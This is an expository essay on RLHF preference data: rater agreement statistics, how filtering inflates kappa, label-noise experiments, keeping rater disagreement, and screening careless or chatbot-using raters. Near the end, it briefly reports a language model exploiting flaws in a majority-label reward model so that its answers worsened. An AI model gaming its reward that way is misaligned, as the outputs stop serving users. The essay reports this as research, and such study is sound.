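Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's measure because, with so many raters, the same people rarely judged the same items. By James's criteria, this is a reason to use Krippendorff's alpha instead. When both measures use squared differences, they usually give similar values, so the choice of which ratings to include matters more than the choice of measure.

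The dataset excludes about half of all the ratings. Between the first and second stages, the team clarified its guidelines on unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. In the same period, Scale AI removed the ratings of people it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others, and the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most out of up to five per answer. For the third stage, the team dropped the roughly 10% of items on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points.

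Of these changes, only the clearer guidelines could make raters better judges, and even those may raise agreement just by setting a convention, as a tie-breaking rule would. Removing distrusted raters improves the labels if they were careless, but worsens the labels if they were the few who checked the facts. The published figures isolate only the effect of dropping disputed items, which raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791.

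The agreement figures for coherence are low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, so even two scores for unrelated answers would usually be close. The raters probably disagreed about as much on coherence as on helpfulness. A rough calculation from the spread of the final scores puts the mean squared difference between two raters of the same answer at about 0.78 for both. But the difference expected by chance is only about 1.36 for coherence, compared with 3.75 for helpfulness, so kappa is 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness.

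### How filtering creates agreement

Keeping only the ratings that agree most closely raises kappa even when the raters guess at random. If five people judge every pair by tossing a coin, at least three of the five tosses must match, so keeping the closest three always leaves three identical ratings. Kappa rises from 0 to 1, although every label is still random.

Dropping disputed items has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose three people score each answer from 1 to 5 at random. There are 125 equally likely combinations:

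| Gap between highest and lowest score | Combinations | Mean squared difference between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.33 |
| 3 or 4 | 60 | 6.67 |

If three raters each choose a score from 1 to 5 at random, without reading the answers, all 125 combinations of scores are equally likely. The mean squared difference between two raters' scores on the same item is 4, the value expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0. If the builder then drops every item whose highest and lowest scores differ by more than 2, 65 combinations remain, and the mean squared difference falls to 1.54. For two scores drawn at random from all the remaining items, it is 3.08. The filter alone therefore raises weighted kappa to 1 − 1.54/3.08 = 0.50.

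Real raters agree more than they would by chance, but filtering can still account for much of their reported agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two answers on the scale later used for HelpSteer3-Preference. Their raw choices had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Trimming the ratings by the same rule as in HelpSteer3-Preference raised it to 0.843, and leaving out pairs with a combined rating of 0 raised it further to 0.878. Both steps came after the raters had finished, so none of the increase reflects better judgement.

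In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those for items left out of the published dataset. They inferred each rater's preference between two answers by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other. Agreement between raters on these preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.389, compared with 0.268 for MultiPref, where raters compared the answers directly.

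| Dataset | What raters judged | Ratings used | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one answer | First collected | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one answer | Filtered | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Unfiltered | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choice between two answers | Unfiltered | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choice between two answers | Filtered | 0.878 |
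| MultiPref | Choice between two answers | Unfiltered | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Choice between two answers | Filtered | 0.890 |

The drop from 0.791 to 0.389 can't be attributed to filtering alone, because agreement on a score and agreement on a preference are different quantities. Suppose that half of the variance in scores comes from the quality of the answers and half from independent errors, so that kappa is about 0.5. Subtracting one score from another combines both errors and removes whatever quality the two answers share. If the true qualities of two answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, kappa for the difference is only about 0.33. Subtraction can also raise agreement, because a strict rater who marks both answers down by a point gives the same difference as a lenient one.

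Asking raters to choose between two answers also reveals preferences that their scores miss. In the filtered data, the raters' combined choice correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores.

HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 can therefore be compared with its predecessor's 0.878, but not with MultiPref's 0.268. Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.890 to strict recruitment, removing underperforming raters and filtering ratings, so it can't be credited to the specialists alone. The multilingual part had the lowest kappa, at 0.857 against 0.896 for the general part, but this doesn't mean its raters were less careful. In absolute terms, they differed about as much as the general part's raters, but their preferences were milder, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance and therefore lowers kappa.

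### Does higher agreement produce better models?

To compare datasets, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each one, always starting from the pretrained Llama 3 70B, and tested the models on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of requests for which it rates the better answer higher, averaged over four categories. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, against 79.1 for OpenAssistant, 73.9 for HH-RLHF and 66.1 for the first HelpSteer.

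These datasets differed in more than their ratings. HelpSteer2 had newer requests and answers from stronger models, whereas a single older model wrote all the answers in the first HelpSteer. The team trained for two passes through each HelpSteer dataset and one pass through the others, to compensate for their different sizes. They also chose the learning rate for HelpSteer2 and reused it for the rest. The lead of almost ten points probably reflects better data, but we can't attribute it to agreement between raters in particular.

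The HelpSteer2-Preference team ran a closer test, using the same answers and the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and undoing the filtering one step at a time:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7 |
| Disputed items put back | 92.7 |
| Disputed items put back, and all ratings used instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

Filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 but improved the reward model by only 1.4 points, far less than the jump in kappa would suggest. The true gain may be even smaller, because the team used RewardBench scores to pick each model's best checkpoint, a saved stage of its training. By 2025 the top reward models exceeded 95% on the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues stopped using it, partly because small differences near the maximum score are not very informative. Still, the improvement fits their view that a smaller, cleaner set is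 better.

### What happens when researchers add errors on purpose

A more direct way to study label quality is to corrupt a known share of the labels and leave everything else unchanged. Simple arithmetic suggests that a reward model should withstand a lot of random corruption. If raters prefer A with probability p, and a share ε of labels is then flipped at random, the probability that the stored label favours A is

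p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, this is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. A is still ahead, but the score gap that fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so with enough data it can stay high even as the model's predicted probabilities move much closer to 0.5.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The reward models, which had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise. That description is generous, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, the model has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

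*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF and measured the effects on reward models' accuracy and score gaps separately. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered an 86-million-parameter model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a routine check could easily miss. Flipping about 16% halved the model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, while a 2-billion-parameter model needed about 33% for the same drop. Wu then used the models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. Even so, the scores that the models trained on flipped labels gave their own picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

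Wrong labels harm a trained chatbot more than the accuracy figures suggest. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted a share of them, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the result with DPO. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the SFT model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong. The study tested small models on two tasks and used another model as the judge, so the thresholds may not carry over to current chatbots.

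On a graded scale, the size of the errors matters as well. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted HelpSteer2's preference labels and trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Labels changed | RewardBench accuracy after random replacement | RewardBench accuracy after a shift of one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
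| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

A random replacement reverses the preference only about three times in seven, so roughly 11% of the labels in the 25% row are reversed. Shifting every label by one step, up or down, did no visible harm. This supports using weighted kappa, which penalizes such shifts only lightly, over percentage agreement, which treats them as complete disagreement. The scores for shifted labels rise and fall without a clear pattern, so differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance.

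#### What random errors cost

Kappa gives an error rate under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of InstructGPT's rater accuracy. If both answers are also equally likely to be right, and each rater has accuracy p, then

κ = (2p − 1)².

The kappa of 0.49 from the worked example implies p = 0.85, or 15% wrong labels with one rater per pair. The error rate would reach 30% only if kappa fell to 0.16. When the preference between two answers is close, finding out which one is ahead takes about 1/κ times as many labels as it would with perfect raters, or roughly twice as many at 0.49. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports results consistent with this. A trend predicted by theory persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, but the fit was looser, which the paper suggests is because noisy labels need more comparisons to average out.

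#### Why consistent errors are worse

Wu also compared two ways of corrupting 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that random flips did about as much harm as flips concentrated on close pairs. But in their test, labels on the closest pairs were as likely to be wrong as right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Random errors tend to cancel out, while consistently reversed labels teach the model a wrong rule. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preference strength improved the reward model, most likely because many of those labels had been wrong from the start.

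Errors that raters share, such as always picking the longer of two close answers, also raise kappa. Mistakes that raters make independently lower kappa but do comparatively little damage. A builder who looks only at kappa might therefore choose the worse of two datasets.

### What to report

James makes the same distinction in general terms. Agreement measures whether raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), not whether the scheme captures what the builder wanted (validity). Oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines that push everyone towards superficial judgements. James recommends publishing a confidence interval, the distribution of labels, how raters were assigned and trained, and examples of ambiguous cases.

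For preference data, builders should also report kappa before and after each filter, along with the share of ratings removed. It is even better to set aside one rating per item before filtering and compare it with the label made from the others. In the example with random scores, the rating set aside would agree with those left after filtering only as often as expected by chance, which would show that the kappa of 0.50 is an artefact.

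It should also be clear whether the figure describes single ratings or combined labels. If errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ).

HelpSteer2's first helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.465, so the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.72 without any filtering. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share.

To check validity, a builder can have experts judge a random sample and compare their verdicts with the labels. Raters' written reasons are weaker evidence. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The swaps were harder to spot because the page did not show the two answers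 side by side, but many rating forms also ask for reasons after the choice.

None of these coefficients suits demonstrations. Raters who judge the same pair choose from the same few options, so a mismatch is informative, but two people who each write an answer about a sourdough starter will produce different texts, and both may be excellent. Scoring the answers by shared wording would reward stock phrases and penalise the variety that a builder hires many writers to get.

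Reviewers can agree on judgements about a finished example, such as whether it is factually correct or follows the style guide. A dataset builder can report kappa for those judgements, along with the share of examples that reviewers accepted, corrected or rejected. The builder can also report an error rate from a random sample, which is easy to interpret. If experts check 200 randomly sampled demonstrations and find factual mistakes in 12, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%.

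## Should disagreement between raters be kept in the data?

Suppose four raters compare two answers to a request. Three prefer answer A, and the fourth strongly prefers answer B. If the fourth rater made a mistake, the builder should remove that rating or let the majority outvote it. But the fourth rater may have wanted something else from the answer, in which case recording only "A preferred" loses information about what people need.

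The best argument for treating disagreement as error is that people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left those pairs out when testing models. Ten people is a small sample, but a difference in values can't easily explain why one person chooses differently three days later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests one reason: some people have no preference until they have to state one. Averaging several ratings cancels out this noise.

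It is unclear how many preference labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share in public datasets at anywhere from a small fraction to nearly half. Labels that were wrong half the time would be no better than coin tosses, so the highest estimates may well count real differences of opinion as errors.

The best argument for keeping disagreement is that some requests have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. Both years are defensible answers, so hiring more raters would not reveal a mistake, and a majority label would teach the model that one of the years is wrong.

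Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that builders should preserve legitimate differences between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They separate these differences from misclicks and misread instructions. Experiments can show how much of the disagreement is legitimate, but they can't settle whether preserving it is an end in itself, because that is a question of values.

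Kraus and Kroll let the answer depend on the task, and distinguish three types:

- **Manifest content** is visible on the surface, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document. Disagreement means that somebody miscounted.
- **Latent pattern content** needs interpretation, such as what an unclear picture shows. Guidelines settle most cases, but some reasonable disagreement remains.
- **Latent projective content** draws on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as whether a text is sexist. Disagreement is part of the result.

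Judging a chatbot's answer can involve all three at once. Whether it gives the right date is a matter of fact, but whether its tone suits the user is not. Kraus and Kroll also argue against keeping every rating in subjective tasks, because raters still get tired and misread instructions.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a data pipeline that deletes logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats other differences between raters as real. For example, it keeps both sets of labels when one rater calls answer A "good" and answer B "normal" while another calls A "good" and B "bad". The rule is cautious, but the disagreement it keeps is mild, since both raters still rank A first.

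### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement using the individual ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one answer and another strongly preferred the other.

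These rates alone don't favour either position. Even if every pair had a right answer, four raters who erred independently and were 83.6% accurate, the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's contractors, would disagree on 1 − 0.836⁴ − 0.164⁴ = 51% of pairs.

The team therefore read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the scheme and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

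| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
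| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The samples were small, so a percentage could easily be off by ten points. The two zeros probably reflect the kinds of requests in HelpSteer2, since MultiPref includes some requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

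The team gives an example of each class:

- Task: a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt.
- Style: a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer takes 356 words and the other 53.
- Refusals: a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, and the other starts listing ways.
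- Errors: a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, since errors played a part in at most a quarter of cases. However, they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. When two answers differ in length, one may also contain a mistake that only one rater noticed.

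Length, the most common cause of disagreement, can reflect either taste or bias. Someone who always wants short answers has a preference that a model could meet. But the lawyers who tended to choose longer answers probably had no particular need for the extra length. To tell taste from bias, researchers would have to follow the same people over many pairs and ask for their reasons.

A forced choice can also make people seem more divided than they are. Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants mark any number of answers as acceptable. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 requests, which the team based on Malaysian online discussions of topics such as religion and language. For 85 requests (79%), at least two answers each had majority support. For a request about the use of Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted an answer that gave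 practical advice, and two also accepted one about language and national identity. Picking a single winner discards the other answers that a majority accepted, which Chua and colleagues call "hidden consensus".

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers independently at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of requests would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, close to the observed 79%. The result shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that they belonged to groups with different outlooks.

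### Who disagrees

Raters seem to disagree partly because their preferences differ, not only because they make random slips. PRISM, whose raters returned for *PRISM-X*, collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries and, as Chua and colleagues summarise it, found that preferences are subjective and depend on context. Zhang and Milli (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. In a related study of 15,000 people, they found that human preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models.

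If both answers to a request take the same outlook, a rater with a different outlook has no way to express it, even if every rating is kept. Zhang and Milli recommend prompting models to write deliberately different answers, and found that this greatly improved what training methods could learn about people's differences.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how ratings vary between groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five answers on five attributes, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the requests concerned gender. A model without safety training wrote the answers, and it was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, so differences between groups are unlikely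 to come from the topics.

| Comparison | Attribute | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower for men |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower for men |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher for conservatives |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher for Black participants |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher for Black participants |
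| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower for the older group |

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, which Ali and colleagues describe as rating answers 18% less toxic. If a woman has an even chance of giving the higher rating, a comparable man has about a 45% chance. Country made no reliable difference to ratings of any attribute. People within each group also disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity, so a person's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate an answer.

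### Why reward models still pick a firm winner

A reward model could in principle respond to divided raters by scoring both answers about equally. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't do this reliably. They trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the average gap between its scores for two answers, on a five-point scale:

| Raters' views of the pair | Average gap |
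|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Mostly judged it a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |

The model favoured one answer in strongly contested pairs almost as confidently as in pairs with a clear winner. Combining the ratings before training only partly explains this, because training on each rating separately did not solve the problem. In MultiPref, that change lowered the predicted probability for the winner from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The model became less confident in general without learning to recognise contested pairs. Because it gives each answer a single score, it also cannot distinguish two equally good answers from two that divide people.

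#### Predicting a distribution of scores

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose extends distributional preference learning, with its mean μ and standard deviation s for each answer. The gap between two answers then has its own normal distribution, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, the team sets ρ from the share of raters who chose a tie. A gap within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong preference. Training adjusts the distributions until the predicted shares match the raters' choices.

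Suppose that the means differ by 0.2 in favour of A. The predictions then depend heavily on the standard deviation of the gap:

| Raters' choice | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | under 1% | 26% |
| A slightly better | 27% | 18% |
| Tie | 64% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 8% | 17% |
| B much better | under 1% | 20% |

An ordinary reward model that gives A a lead of 0.2 can't show whether most people would accept either answer or nearly half feel strongly and disagree about which is better.

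For HelpSteer2, the team also built a simpler version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The team used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detects strongly diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random diverging pair a higher score than a random pair on which raters agreed, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small score gap counted as the sign of divergence. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 better than ordinary models trained on the same data.

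The version with means and standard deviations predicted raters' choices as accurately as ordinary reward models did. An earlier form of distributional preference learning, which ignores ties and strength of preference, was much less accurate and worse at detecting divergence. But even with an AUROC of 0.65, the detector ranks a diverging pair below one that raters agree on about a third of the time, so it is good enough to choose pairs for a closer look but not to decide automatically which disagreements are real.

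#### What comparisons can't reveal

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a deeper problem with these models, which is that comparisons alone cannot determine how large the standard deviations are. Suppose that two answers have mean scores of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. If we treat the scores as independent, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is Φ(1 / √(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(1) = 84%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten also gives 84%, so no number of comparisons can reveal which set is right.

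Fang and colleagues solve this by adding a judgement of each answer on its own. They choose two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, that divide answers into poor, middling and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal values that match the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% above the upper one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

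In the experiments, however, an existing reward model or a language model made these judgements instead of people. It scored each answer, and the researchers divided the scores into three bands. On MultiPref, adding labels from a reward model called Skywork raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 82.1%, but lowered it from 57.7% to 56.3% on PPE-P, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers. The RewardBench gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's scores rather than from a better account of human disagreement. On HelpSteer3, the same change improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

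### Does keeping disagreement improve the trained model?

Ali and colleagues tested language models rather than reward models. They combined their toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity | Estimated number of ratings |
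|---|---|---|
| All | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| The majority, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only those on which everyone agreed | −0.039 | 260 |

The paper doesn't report the size of each training set, so the last column gives estimates based on the 5,475 toxicity ratings, the 1,761 distinct answers and the roughly 15% of answers to which all raters gave the same score.

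Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. The quantity of data could also explain part of the result. The full set is about three times as large as the majority set and twenty times as large as the consensus set, so the poor result for consensus may have little to do with disagreement.

Averaging is a fairer comparison because it leaves as many training labels as majority voting does. It worked almost as well as keeping every rating, and the paper calls the two comparable. Yet someone who regards disagreement as error would recommend averaging. Majority voting is a poor rule for a five-point scale. If three people enter 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the random tie-break keeps one person's rating. This probably explains why majority voting did barely better than a single rater.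 The experiment gives builders a good reason to avoid majority votes on such scales, but it doesn't show that averaging loses anything important.

Lower toxicity is also a poor measure of respect for diverse views. A model that gave the same bland reply to every question about gender would have a toxicity score close to 0. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer using one definition of toxicity, and the team compared its scores with those of two human experts on only 50 answers, finding 85% agreement.

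In the team's comparison of groups, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. A builder who chose raters by this score alone would discard men's ratings, making the views in the data less diverse. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but these scores don't measure which model serves more people. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people from each group to judge the trained models.

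The same study tested how the number of rating options affects training. Training on the original five-point scores lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 on a three-point version and 0.198 on a two-point version. All the raters had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged options afterwards to make the shorter versions. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data. The results suggest that builders should not simplify ratings after collecting them, but they don't show how people would have used a shorter scale.

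### What builders can do, and what it costs

Individual ratings are needed both to model different tastes and to estimate which raters make mistakes, so releasing them helps whichever explanation of disagreement is right. HelpSteer2 at first offered only average scores, but Xu and colleagues note that a later update added the individual ones. The main drawback is that each item needs several raters, so a fixed budget covers fewer items. Xu and colleagues also want builders to recruit raters who reflect the people the model will serve and to record the raters' backgrounds. They accept that this costs more. Detailed backgrounds also make it easier to identify raters.

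For uses that still require one decision, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A dataset could likewise store one label for training along with the minority's ratings and reasons.

**Training on soft labels.** A soft label is the share of raters who chose an answer. If three of four people chose A, the target is 0.75, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score leads by log 3 ≈ 1.10. With a hard label of "A preferred", the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Soft labels need no extra computation once the ratings exist. When every pair has the same number of raters, training on soft labels is equivalent to pooling all the ratings, so it produces the same Borda order as the pooled fit.

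The results in Fang and colleagues are mixed. These are the accuracies of their 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Soft labels had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. When the team used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model, the reward model trained on majority labels soon led the language model to exploit flaws in the scores, and its answers got worse. But soft labels don't record why raters disagree, and the language model still gives everyone the same answer.

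**Training separate models for groups** lets answers differ between users, but it divides the data. Only 138 of Ali and colleagues' participants were Black, and they gave about 690 toxicity ratings. The builder must also find out or guess which group a user belongs to. Because people in the same group disagree so much, many users would still get answers that suit somebody else.

**A model can ask the user** which meaning they intend when a request has several valid readings. A short question can settle this, but it takes the user's time and doesn't resolve disagreements caused by factual errors. Models that ask also do worse in automatic evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ambiguous requests, a language model judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and answers that covered several readings 8.48. In WildBench, a benchmark that also uses such a judge, they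 found six ambiguous requests to which one model had replied with a question, and that reply lost in five of them. A builder who picks models by these scores will tend to reject the ones that ask.

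## How are careless, copied and machine-written contributions kept out?

A rating that goes against the majority can be worth keeping, but only if the rater read the answers. Some contributors guess, paste in other people's text, or let a chatbot do the task, so dataset builders use a series of checks to catch them. Contributors who secretly use a language model are now the hardest to catch, because the result looks like careful work.

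### One contractor's work, check by check

Suppose a dataset builder hires a contractor who writes 20 answers and compares 200 pairs of responses in the first week. One of the written answers explains how to freeze cooked rice.

An entry test, such as the one OpenAI gave its contractors, catches people who lack the language or the skill. But it measures what candidates can do when they are trying, and a candidate at home can pass with a chatbot's help. A simpler screen is a worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that clients accepted. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two online marketplaces for small paid tasks. They admitted only people with approval rates above 98%, but still suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using a language model. On Prolific,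 at least, a high approval rate is weak evidence of careful work, because clients approve almost everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that researchers there approved 99.6% of the submissions for which workers had used ChatGPT and 99.7% of the rest.

Training teaches conventions that even a capable newcomer could not guess. For example, PLLuM's four-week course taught the conventions of formal Polish. Training prevents misunderstandings but does little to stop someone who knows the rules and ignores them.

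Next, the builder mixes known-answer items into the 200 pairs. In one, an answer advises leaving cooked rice out overnight, so a careful rater should reject it. Such items catch raters who guess, but miss those who judge the obvious cases carefully and click through the close ones. A chatbot will also usually get these items right, so they are unlikely to expose a rater who uses one.

A computer can check response times and search for duplicate text. A rater who compares two long answers in four seconds has not read them, and the search finds answers that a contractor copied from a website or submitted twice. These checks miss paraphrased copies and chatbot users, who are not necessarily fast. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else about six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Network addresses can expose groups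 of accounts. About 41% of the MTurk participants had addresses closely related to another participant's, which may mean that they worked together. None of the Prolific participants had such addresses.

A second person then reviews the written answers. This reviewer will notice a missing step or broken formatting, but may miss a fluently written mistake on an unfamiliar subject and can't see how the text was produced. An expert can audit the ratings by independently judging a sample of the same pairs. This can reveal that a rater has drifted from the guidelines, but only if the sample is large.

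Finally, the builder removes personal data. A program can find email addresses and phone numbers, but it will probably miss a request that mentions a village, an employer and a rare illness, which together may identify one person. People therefore have to check the requests too.

### How many items does it take to spot a guesser?

Suppose a competent rater gets 90% of known-answer items right and a guesser gets 50%. With n items and a pass mark of k, a rater of accuracy p passes with probability

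Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n.

| Items | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Competent rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 1.1% |

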